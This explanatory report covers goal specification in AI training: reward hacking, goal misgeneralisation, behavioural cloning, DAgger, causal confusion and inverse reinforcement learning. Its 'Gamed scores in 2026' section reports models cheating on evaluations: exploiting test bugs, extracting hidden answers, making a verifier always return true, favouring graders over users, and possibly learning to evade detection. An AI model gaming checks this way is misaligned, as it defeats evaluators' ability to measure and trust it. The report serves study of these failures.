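# Specifying AI goals by demonstration or by decomposition, and how such goals go wrong

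## Background: how hand-written rewards fail, and the two alternatives

Reinforcement learning (RL) methods train a computer system by trial and error. A scoring rule assigns a number to each situation or action, and training adjusts the system to increase the total. Writing the rule is easy for chess, because winning has an exact definition, but hard for driving a car or holding a conversation, because nobody knows how to write a rule that gives high numbers only to the behaviour people want.

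Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to tell a system what to do. In specification by demonstration, a designer performs the task and the system learns from the recording. In specification by decomposition, the designer breaks the task into parts and shows, scores or answers the parts separately. "Specification" here means whatever the designer supplies to convey the goal, whether a reward, a set of demonstrations or a scheme for dividing up questions.

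### A robot that delivers parcels

Suppose a robot in a storeroom has one parcel to deliver. The *state* at each moment is where the robot stands, where the parcel lies, whether the gripper is holding it, and how many steps remain. In each state the robot takes an *action*, such as rolling forward, lifting the parcel or setting it down. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over a whole run.

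A run lasts 100 steps. The designer wants the parcel on a shelf and writes the obvious rule, which gives +1 each time the robot sets a parcel down on a shelf and 0 otherwise. Delivering the parcel takes 20 steps. If the robot then stands still for the other 80, its return is 1. If it instead keeps lifting the parcel off the shelf and putting it back, at 2 steps per cycle, it completes 40 cycles in those 80 steps and its return is 41.

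RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write the quantity to maximise in state s_i as the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later ones:

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ], summed over the later steps j = i+1, …, T

Here a is the action that the policy chooses, T is the last step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, the looping robot collects 41 and the robot that behaves as intended collects 1. With γ = 0.9, the looping robot still collects about 5.3 times as much, and it collects more for any γ above 0. The designer therefore cannot fix the problem by adjusting γ, except by setting it to 0, which makes the policy ignore all future rewards.

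The fault lies in the rule, not the training. The rule rewards a *proxy*, something measurable that goes along with the intended goal in some situations but not in others. For the first 20 steps, setting a parcel on a shelf is the same event as delivering it. After that, setting a parcel on a shelf no longer means delivering it, but still adds to the return. *Gaming* means scoring well on the specification through behaviour the designer did not want; many papers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells a well-known case similar to the parcel loop, in which a simulated racing boat drove in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race.

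A weak learner might never discover the loop. If the robot never happens to lift a parcel it has already shelved, training can't reinforce doing so, and the robot behaves as intended despite the bad rule. Farquhar and colleagues note that the mismatch between what designers want and what they reward matters more as RL improves, because better exploration and optimisation find more of the high-scoring policies. So if a reward function caused no trouble with last year's system, that is only weak evidence that it will cause none with next year's.

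Designers usually respond by patching the rule. On seeing the loop, the designer changes the rule so that each parcel counts once. The new rule still gives the full point for the wrong shelf, so the designer adds that the shelf must match the parcel's label. Each repair depends on someone noticing the bad behaviour. This is easy when a robot keeps moving the same box, but much harder when a system has learned a strategy that no human understands, as Farquhar and colleagues fear could happen.

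### A correct rule and the wrong goal

The patched rule gives +1 once, when the parcel first reaches the shelf on its label. Even if this rule captures everything the designer cares about, the robot can still go wrong.

In every training room, the correct shelf is blue. "Take the parcel to the shelf on its label" and "take the parcel to the blue shelf" therefore prescribe the same movements and earn the same return, 1 per run, so training cannot separate them by score. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general situation in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two versions of a learned function can both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the learner's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers used to set its initial parameters. If the robot has learned the blue-shelf version, nobody will find out until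 it enters a storeroom where the label names a grey shelf and there is also a blue one. It will then take the parcel to the blue shelf and earn 0.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system trained on correct feedback competently pursues a different goal in new situations. The new storeroom is an instance of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. A robot that rolls into a wall because someone has mounted its camera upside down has also failed under distribution shift, but it isn't competently pursuing any particular goal. Shah and colleagues use a formal criterion to separate such breakdowns from goal misgeneralisation: whether the system was able to do the intended task in the new setting. They make this distinction because a capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has merely stopped working.

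Gaming and goal misgeneralisation can look alike to a bystander, but they differ in how the reward function scores the bad behaviour. The looping robot scores 41, while doing the task as intended scores 1, so the fault is in the reward function. The blue-shelf robot scores 0, which is the correct score for its behaviour. Rewriting the reward function stops the looping but does nothing for the blue-shelf robot, whose reward function was already right. Training in rooms with grey shelves helps the blue-shelf robot but does not stop the looping, which scores higher whatever colour the shelves are.

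Writers in the field do not always keep to this distinction. Rogero applies the term "reward hacking" to models that learned to detect pneumonia in chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans. If the training scans were labelled correctly, the designer's feedback was correct and the models learned a proxy that happened to fit it. As this report uses the terms, that is much closer to goal misgeneralisation.

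### Gamed scores in 2026

A robot with a badly written rule is a toy example. The best evidence that the leading AI companies have not since learned to write better rules comes from an attempt to measure a model. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time humans typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a 10-hour horizon has even odds of completing a job that takes a skilled person 10 hours, however long the model itself runs.

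METR's tasks are pieces of software work. It counts as cheating any gain in score that comes from exploiting bugs in the test environment or from strategies the task rules out. On one task Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same set-up, often enough that the measurement fell apart:

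| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The first figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the rival company Anthropic, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the evaluators classify the gaming. Discarding the gamed attempts does not make the estimate reliable, because it leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

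METR's scores were not used to train Sol, so this result shows that a current model games a written test, but not where the habit came from. METR also thinks the rate depends partly on its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Rogero provides separate evidence from training. He reprints reasoning that OpenAI models wrote out during training, in which a model plans to make a verification function return "true" whatever it receives. He also reports an experiment on the OpenAI model o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. When the researchers set the grading algorithm's preferences against the human user's instructions, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. This is what we would expect if successful gaming raises the score and training reinforces whatever raised the score.

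The easiest repair is to add a sentence to the specification, but this has a poor record. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model gamed a task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, is more hopeful. He told IT Brew, in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, that guardrails like "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the tendency to cheat in newer systems.

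Newer systems also differ widely. On CheatBench, a test from Mazeika's organisation, Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest probability of cheating, at 11%, and Grok has the highest of the models IT Brew lists, at 78%. The testing company Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios and found gaming in 0.8% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the UA.News summary *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The two tests measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both suggest that capable models do not necessarily have high rates. The studies Rogero collects disagree on whether more capable models game more or less.

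Low rates of gaming can also be misleading, because they include only the gaming that someone detects. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was overt, and wrote that a sharp drop in later models could be a reason for more concern, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

### Three sources of a training signal

If written scores are so easy to game, why do designers use them? Largely because a score is what training needs, and a written one costs nothing to apply a million times. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where such a signal can come from. They cross three sources with two kinds of training: supervised learning, in which the system learns from examples with the right answer attached, and RL. Their examples fill six boxes:

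| Source of the signal | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | Learning data structures | Playing games |
| A human | Classifying images | Driving "well" |
| Beyond human scale | Long-term prediction | Designing a transit system |

An algorithm can supply the signal when a program can check success or generate correct examples, as in Go. The delivery robot's shelf counter and the hidden tests in METR's software tasks are both signals of this kind.

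People can often tell good from bad where no program can. They can label images, steer a robot by remote control, or judge a system's behaviour so that training can fit a reward function to their judgements. For the delivery robot, someone steers it while it carries a few dozen parcels to their shelves. No parcel in the recordings is lifted off its shelf and put back, and a robot that simply copies them has no count of shelved parcels to increase.

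Neither method works for some tasks. Christiano and colleagues mention setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network, where a single person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge how well a machine is doing it. A machine could in principle learn from the results, but learning is very slow when the signal arrives only after several years of economic growth. They observe that designers often use a short-term proxy instead, which stops tracking the real goal when a system optimises it hard. Their example is user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system trained to maximise satisfaction ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the people who give the ratings.

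Recent results fit this division. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, where a program can check the answer. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. A missing training signal is a plausible cause of the gap, but the test does not rule out other causes.

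Decomposition is meant for tasks that neither programs nor people can judge directly. Christiano and colleagues propose dividing such a task, with AI help, into simpler ones for which a person or an algorithm can provide a training signal. Their method, iterated amplification, trains a model on answers that a person builds from the model's own answers to simpler subquestions. Designers also divide tasks that they could judge whole, to give the learner more feedback. For example, a designer can divide the robot's job into reaching the parcel, lifting it, finding the shelf and setting the parcel down, and reward each part as the robot completes it.

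Replacing a hand-written score for the whole task does not by itself make either alternative safe. A human signal can also be a proxy for the intended goal. Rogero describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the person watching. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained on human ratings can become sycophantic and tell users what they would like to hear. A score for one part of a task can fail in the same way as a score for the whole. For every form of demonstration and decomposition, we therefore need to ask whether it avoids the failures of hand-written rewards and whether it introduces failures of its own.

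## Copying the demonstrator's actions: behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use a demonstration. The designer records what a demonstrator did in each situation and trains a policy to predict those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method back to 1964. The method is now the usual starting point for teaching robots to handle objects, and the same loss is used to train language models, with the next piece of text as the action.

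### From recordings to a policy

Suppose the designer steers the delivery robot by remote control through 50 deliveries of 20 steps each. A log stores the state and the designer's action at every step, which makes 1,000 pairs. It contains no rewards. The policy π(a | s) gives a probability to each action a in state s, and training adjusts its parameters to minimise

L(π) = − Σ log π(a_i | s_i), summed over all recorded pairs i

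Minimising L is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. If the designer lifted the parcel in some state and the policy gives lifting a probability of 0.9, that state-action pair adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, so the loss heavily penalises a policy that treats a demonstrated action as nearly impossible. After training, the robot reads its state, draws an action from π, carries it out and repeats.

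Demonstrators do not always do the same thing in the same place. If a crate stands in the aisle and the designer passes it on the left in 70% of runs and on the right in 30%, the policy with the lowest loss gives those two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the policy instead outputs a single steering angle and is trained to minimise the squared distance from the recorded angles, it does best by outputting their average, which may point the robot at the crate. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), cites an insertion task with a tolerance of 1 mm, in which a cloning method that can represent several alternatives succeeded in 83.3% of attempts and squared-error regression in 6.7%.

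### Doing what the data do, mistakes included

Cloning removes the incentive behind the parcel loop because there is no reward to collect. No recording shows anyone lifting a shelved parcel, so giving that action any probability takes probability away from the recorded actions and raises the loss. Training computes the loss from fixed recordings, regardless of what the policy would bring about in the storeroom. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the demonstrator's, so better optimisation brings the policy closer to the demonstrator instead of finding new ways to game a score.

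The drawback is that the specification now includes everything the demonstrator did. If the designer clips the shelf with the parcel in one delivery out of ten, the lowest-loss policy also clips it in one out of ten, because the log doesn't distinguish slips from intended movements. Gao and colleagues note that real demonstrations contain errors and a mixture of operator styles. Deleting the bad runs helps, but someone has to notice them first, as with patching a reward. Cloning is also not designed to outperform the demonstrator. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) measure a cloned policy by how far its reward falls short of the demonstrator's, without assuming that the demonstrator performs well.

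The robomimic study, which Gao and colleagues summarise, compared six methods of learning from fixed data on five simulated and three real tasks. It found that low loss on held-out recordings did not guarantee success at the task. The loss is a proxy that measures agreement with the demonstrator in states the demonstrator reached, but a robot acting alone reaches other states.

### How small errors compound

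Suppose the cloned robot turns slightly too early and ends up half a metre from any path in the recordings. It has no examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to err again, and the next error takes it further away. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad it can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Let T be the number of steps in a run (the *horizon*), and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, and π* is the demonstrator's policy, then

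J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

One factor of T arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and the other because, in the worst case, it performs as badly as possible at every step after that.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the robot would make one mistake per run on average if mistakes had no after-effects. The bound allows an extra cost of 0.01 × 100² = 100, which means failure at every step. The bound is looser than necessary. A robot that errs with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers has a 63% chance of going wrong during the run, and on average it spends 37 of its 100 steps lost. The quadratic growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. With ε = 0.001, the same robot spends an average of 4.9 steps lost in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the number of lost steps.

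Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let that policy control the robot, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those states.
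4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

After a few rounds the data include the spot half a metre off the path, labelled with the action that leads back. The cost of the resulting policy is bounded by

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on the states that the learner visits. The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the robot overshoots a turn and a person could correct it in two steps, u is about 2, and with ε = 0.01 and T = 100 the extra cost is at most about 2. If a wrong action drops the parcel somewhere nobody can retrieve it, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to εT². DAgger therefore helps with mistakes that a competent person could undo. It also has to keep ε low over a more varied set of states, which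 may take a more flexible policy.

Experiments by Ross and colleagues fit this account. They trained a controller to steer a kart around a floating track in the video game Super Tux Kart from a human's demonstrations. Extra laps of ordinary demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, which collected one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, a position that never appeared in the planner's demonstrations, but it learned to get out with DAgger.

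### When long tasks are no harder, and when they are much harder

DAgger is expensive, because someone has to label states that the learner chose. For fourteen years the quadratic bound was the main theoretical reason to pay that price. Foster and colleagues showed that the reason is weaker than it looked. They study cloning with the log loss given above and a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

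8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The horizon does not appear. Suppose a delivery earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the learner chooses among a million policies, and δ is 0.05. Then 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the designer's, whether a delivery takes 20 steps or 2,000.

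This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. They take the error per step as given and multiply it by T to bound the chance of any mistake in a run, whereas Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. The learner and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions. Training on n whole runs reduces it in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the runs' length.

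The result has conditions. The policy class must contain the demonstrator's own policy, and one set of parameters must serve all time steps. For a demonstrator who never varies, the bounds grow as follows, where H is the horizon:

| | Shared parameters | A separate policy for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R/n | HR/n |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | H/n | H²/n |

Almost all practical systems share parameters, and Foster and colleagues prove that for such systems no method of querying the demonstrator does better than behavioural cloning across all policy classes. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon. But if the demonstrator's choices are random and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with H².

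Later work examines what happens when these conditions fail. The learner may be unable to match the demonstrator, for instance because a robot gripper has fewer joints than a human hand. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues) describes such mismatches as common in practice and argues that they make compounding error worse. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) cites a proof that error amplification returns in these cases. If the demonstrator's recorded actions are noisy, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that every method restricted to fixed recordings can face difficulty that grows exponentially with the horizon.

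Continuous actions raise a separate problem because the learner can't match them exactly. A chess program can pick the expert's move, but a robot arm has zero probability of reproducing a joint angle to the last decimal. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that earlier guarantees rely on exact matches. They construct tasks where small disturbances die away and the demonstrator behaves smoothly, yet the cloned policy's error in use is still at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable in training, where H is the number of steps. That factor is 131 at 100 steps and over 17,000 at 200, although the error eventually reaches a cap. The proof uses two systems that look alike in the recordings, but the control rule that steadies one destabilises the other. In their simulation, the learned policies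 at first did better than sending no commands at all, but did worse in the long run.

This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues saw nothing like it in their simulated walker, which also has continuous actions. The lower bound applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues show that more complex policies can avoid it on their examples, and that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) creates this spread by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the recordings include recoveries from many small deviations. In that analysis, this makes DAgger's repeated queries unnecessary. However, Simchowitz and colleagues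 prove that if the dynamics are unstable, no method using only recordings avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

### Braking when the brake light is on

A policy can also learn to predict the demonstrator's actions from the wrong cues. De Haan and colleagues imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

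The loss barely reflects the problem. Suppose that in every 1,000 video frames the driver brakes once, for 20 frames in a row, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" misses the first braking frame, when the driver sees the pedestrian, and brakes for one frame too long. It still agrees with the driver on 998 of the 1,000 frames. But when the network drives by this rule, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

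De Haan and colleagues call this *causal misidentification*, and most later papers call it causal confusion. The pedestrian causes the driver to brake, whoever is driving. The light is an effect of earlier braking, so its link with the next action depends on the driver having acted first. Extra information can therefore make a policy worse, because an added input may predict the driver's actions well in the recordings but stop being a good guide once the policy is in control.

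To test this, they trained pairs of policies with identical networks on the same demonstrations, using two simulated control problems (MountainCar and Hopper) and three Atari games. In the "confounded" version, the input included the previous action, which they drew as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. In the "original" version, they left that information out or replaced it with noise. Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The original policies approached the expert's score as the data grew, while the confounded ones needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy played worse than the original one even though it predicted held-out actions better, so poor fitting cannot explain the gap.

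They also reprint results by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game, where one policy saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

| | Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

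The policy with history predicted the demonstrator better and drove worse on all three measures. This is weaker evidence than the paired experiments, because the spreads are wide and Wang and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate causal confusion. It matters because nobody added the misleading input to cause a failure, and a designer would naturally include a car's recent path.

To remedy this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works. They either run the candidate policies and compare their total reward, or ask the expert about the states where the candidates disagree most. On MountainCar and Hopper, comparing rewards closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. Expert queries closed part of it, using far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.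 On the Atari games, only comparing rewards worked. The more reliable method therefore needs a reward function, which the designer used demonstrations to avoid specifying.

Later researchers have looked for less demanding fixes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common form of the problem, in which the policy simply repeats the previous action, with a method that needs no access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to find inputs they can safely mask, without expert queries or rewards. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human was looking to steer the network towards the relevant parts of the image. We cannot tell from the loss whether a policy that brakes for the wrong reason has a goal of its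 own.

### Robot imitation in 2026

Despite these problems, cloning dominates robot learning. The leading systems are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), nearly every large training effort since 2023 has departed from the textbook method by using *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of it before the next observation.

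*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation for why chunking helps, which is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances for errors to compound. Lazzati and colleagues tested this on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The delayed policy matched or beat chunking even though it makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, which suggests that making fewer decisions is not what controls compounding error. Part of the reason it did well is that the recorded actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown 10 steps earlier, as one would expect if the demonstrators reacted with a lag. Acting on older observations also reduced compounding error. In other settings, a delay alone was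 not enough, and chunking benefited from combining predictions made at different times, which works much like averaging several models.

Gao and colleagues still list the gap between demonstrated states and the states a policy reaches as a limitation shared by all variants of cloning. One response is to collect more varied demonstrations. Their survey suggests recording new objects and surroundings once further repetitions add little. Another response is to have people correct the robot as it works, using DAgger-style methods that reduce the labelling required. In HG-DAgger, a person takes over when the robot struggles. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help in states that look unfamiliar or risky.

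The strongest result in the survey comes from HIL-SERL, which adds reinforcement learning. It starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and continues by trial and error on the real robot, with a person stepping in when needed. Its mean success rate was 100%, against 49.7% for the imitation baseline. But learning by trial and error requires a score, which comes from a classifier trained to recognise success. The system's designers have to keep adding examples to correct the classifier's mistakes.

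## Inferring a reward from demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning

A robot trained by behavioural cloning has nothing to copy once it drifts half a metre off the recorded paths. Given the goal the designer was pursuing in the recordings, it could plan its own way back. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer that goal by searching for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a policy. The robot then maximises the inferred reward by ordinary reinforcement learning or planning.

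Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) summarise the method as finding the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also list reasons to infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour. The machine may have to outperform the person or work in a new environment, or people may want to inspect its goal. A reward is also often a much shorter description of the task. "Put the parcel on the shelf named on its label" fits on one line, while a policy needs an action for every position of the robot and the parcel.

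How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for imitation, a wrong reward does no harm as long as it helps the robot behave like the demonstrator. If the aim is to learn what a person wants, the reward itself has to be right. A designer needs this accuracy if they use demonstrations because they can't write the reward down, and want the robot to work in rooms where nobody has recorded a demonstration.

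### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Demonstrators make mistakes, so an IRL method needs some account of how a person's behaviour relates to their reward. The most popular account comes from *maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. It assumes that the demonstrator is *noisily rational*, which means that better runs are more likely but worse ones still happen. If every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a run τ is

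P(τ | θ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(R_θ(τ′)), summed over all possible runs τ′

Here θ is the unknown parameters of the reward function, and R_θ(τ) is the total reward that function gives the run. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a run's probability by about 2.7, and runs with equal reward are equally likely. The name comes from the fact that, of all the distributions over runs that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least about everything else.

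Take the designer who clips the shelf in one delivery out of ten. Suppose the 50 recordings are otherwise alike, so that there are only two kinds of run, clean and clipped, and let the reward be −c for a clip. The unknown parameter is c, and training finds it as follows:

1. Start with c = 0. Both kinds of run then have the same reward, so the model predicts a clip in half of all deliveries.
2. Compare this with the recordings, which contain 0.1 clips per delivery. The model predicts too many, so raise c.
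3. Recalculate. At c = 1 the model predicts a clip in 27% of deliveries, which is still too many.
4. Stop when the prediction matches the recordings. This happens at c = ln 9, or about 2.2, where a clean run is nine times as likely as a clipped one.

The same procedure works for any reward that is a weighted sum of measurable features. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a feature's weight is that feature's average in the recordings minus its average under the model. Choosing weights that make these averages match for every feature therefore gives the reward under which the recordings are most probable.

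The cloned robot reproduced the clips. A robot that maximises the inferred reward loses 2.2 for each clip and gains nothing from it, so it avoids clipping whenever it can. Maximum-entropy IRL treats the five clipped runs as noise around a preference for clean ones, so the learner can outperform its teacher.

Real tasks have far too many possible runs to list. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give the pair of equations that replaces the sum:

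Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions a

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting noisily afterwards, and V(s) is a softened maximum of those values. The demonstrator takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Training adjusts θ to minimise the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, which is the same loss as in behavioural cloning. But here every action probability must come from a single reward function through these equations, so a recording made in one aisle affects what the robot does in another. This version, *maximum causal entropy*, also covers actions with uncertain outcomes.

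### Two rewards that fit the same recordings

Suppose that in all 50 recordings the correct shelf is red, and that nothing else in the storeroom is. One candidate reward pays for "parcel on the shelf" and another for "parcel at the red object". Every possible run in that room earns the same total under both, so both give the recordings the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two rewards after seeing the recordings are the odds beforehand multiplied by one likelihood ratio per recording:

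posterior odds = prior odds × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = prior odds

If the two rewards were equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely after 50 recordings, and would be after 50,000. Unlike the blue-shelf robot, whose reward was correct, this robot has a reward that is in doubt before any policy exists.

One recording from a different room helps more than all of these. Say the new storeroom has a grey shelf and a red bin, and the designer takes the parcel to the shelf. If that run has probability 0.9 under the shelf reward and 0.1 under the red-object reward, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the probability of the shelf reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A second such recording raises it to 0.99. A designer with time for only a few more demonstrations should therefore record them in rooms where the best action differs between the plausible rewards.

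A designer who calculates these probabilities can see that the two rewards are tied. But Hong and colleagues note that researchers generally prefer maximum-likelihood methods to Bayesian ones, which scale less well to complicated environments. A maximum-likelihood method returns a single reward, so given the 50 red-shelf recordings, it returns one of the tied rewards, or some mixture of them, without showing that they were tied.

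Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. For example, doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policies are best. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of a positive scale factor, potential-based shaping (which adds terms that cancel over a run), and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. With unlimited recordings of a demonstrator who is noisily rational in the assumed way, IRL recovers the reward up to harmless changes of this kind. Recordings of a perfect demonstrator contain less information, because they show which policies are best but not how the rest compare. A person who makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely also reveals how much each mistake matters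 to them.

This guarantee covers only the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. Skalse and Abate show that if the effects of actions or the discount change, none of the standard models of the demonstrator can guarantee that the inferred reward still favours the right policy. That weakens one of the main reasons for inferring a reward, which is to use it in a new environment. Cao and colleagues found in 2021 that demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

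### Preferences and biases

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that demonstrations in new storerooms do not resolve. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, so further recordings would add nothing, and ask which pairs of p and R could produce it.

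Any reward is. For each one there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. The designer who delivers parcels and occasionally clips a shelf could be any of the following:

| Planner | Reward | What the designer would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, with occasional slips | Parcels on the right shelves, undamaged | Someone trying to deliver parcels |
| Always follows π, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Someone who wants nothing |
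| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, otherwise 0 | Someone who wants to make exactly these movements, clips included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, otherwise 0 | Someone who dislikes exactly these movements and always makes them |
| The competent planner in reverse | The first reward with its sign changed | Someone who wants parcels off their shelves and consistently fails |

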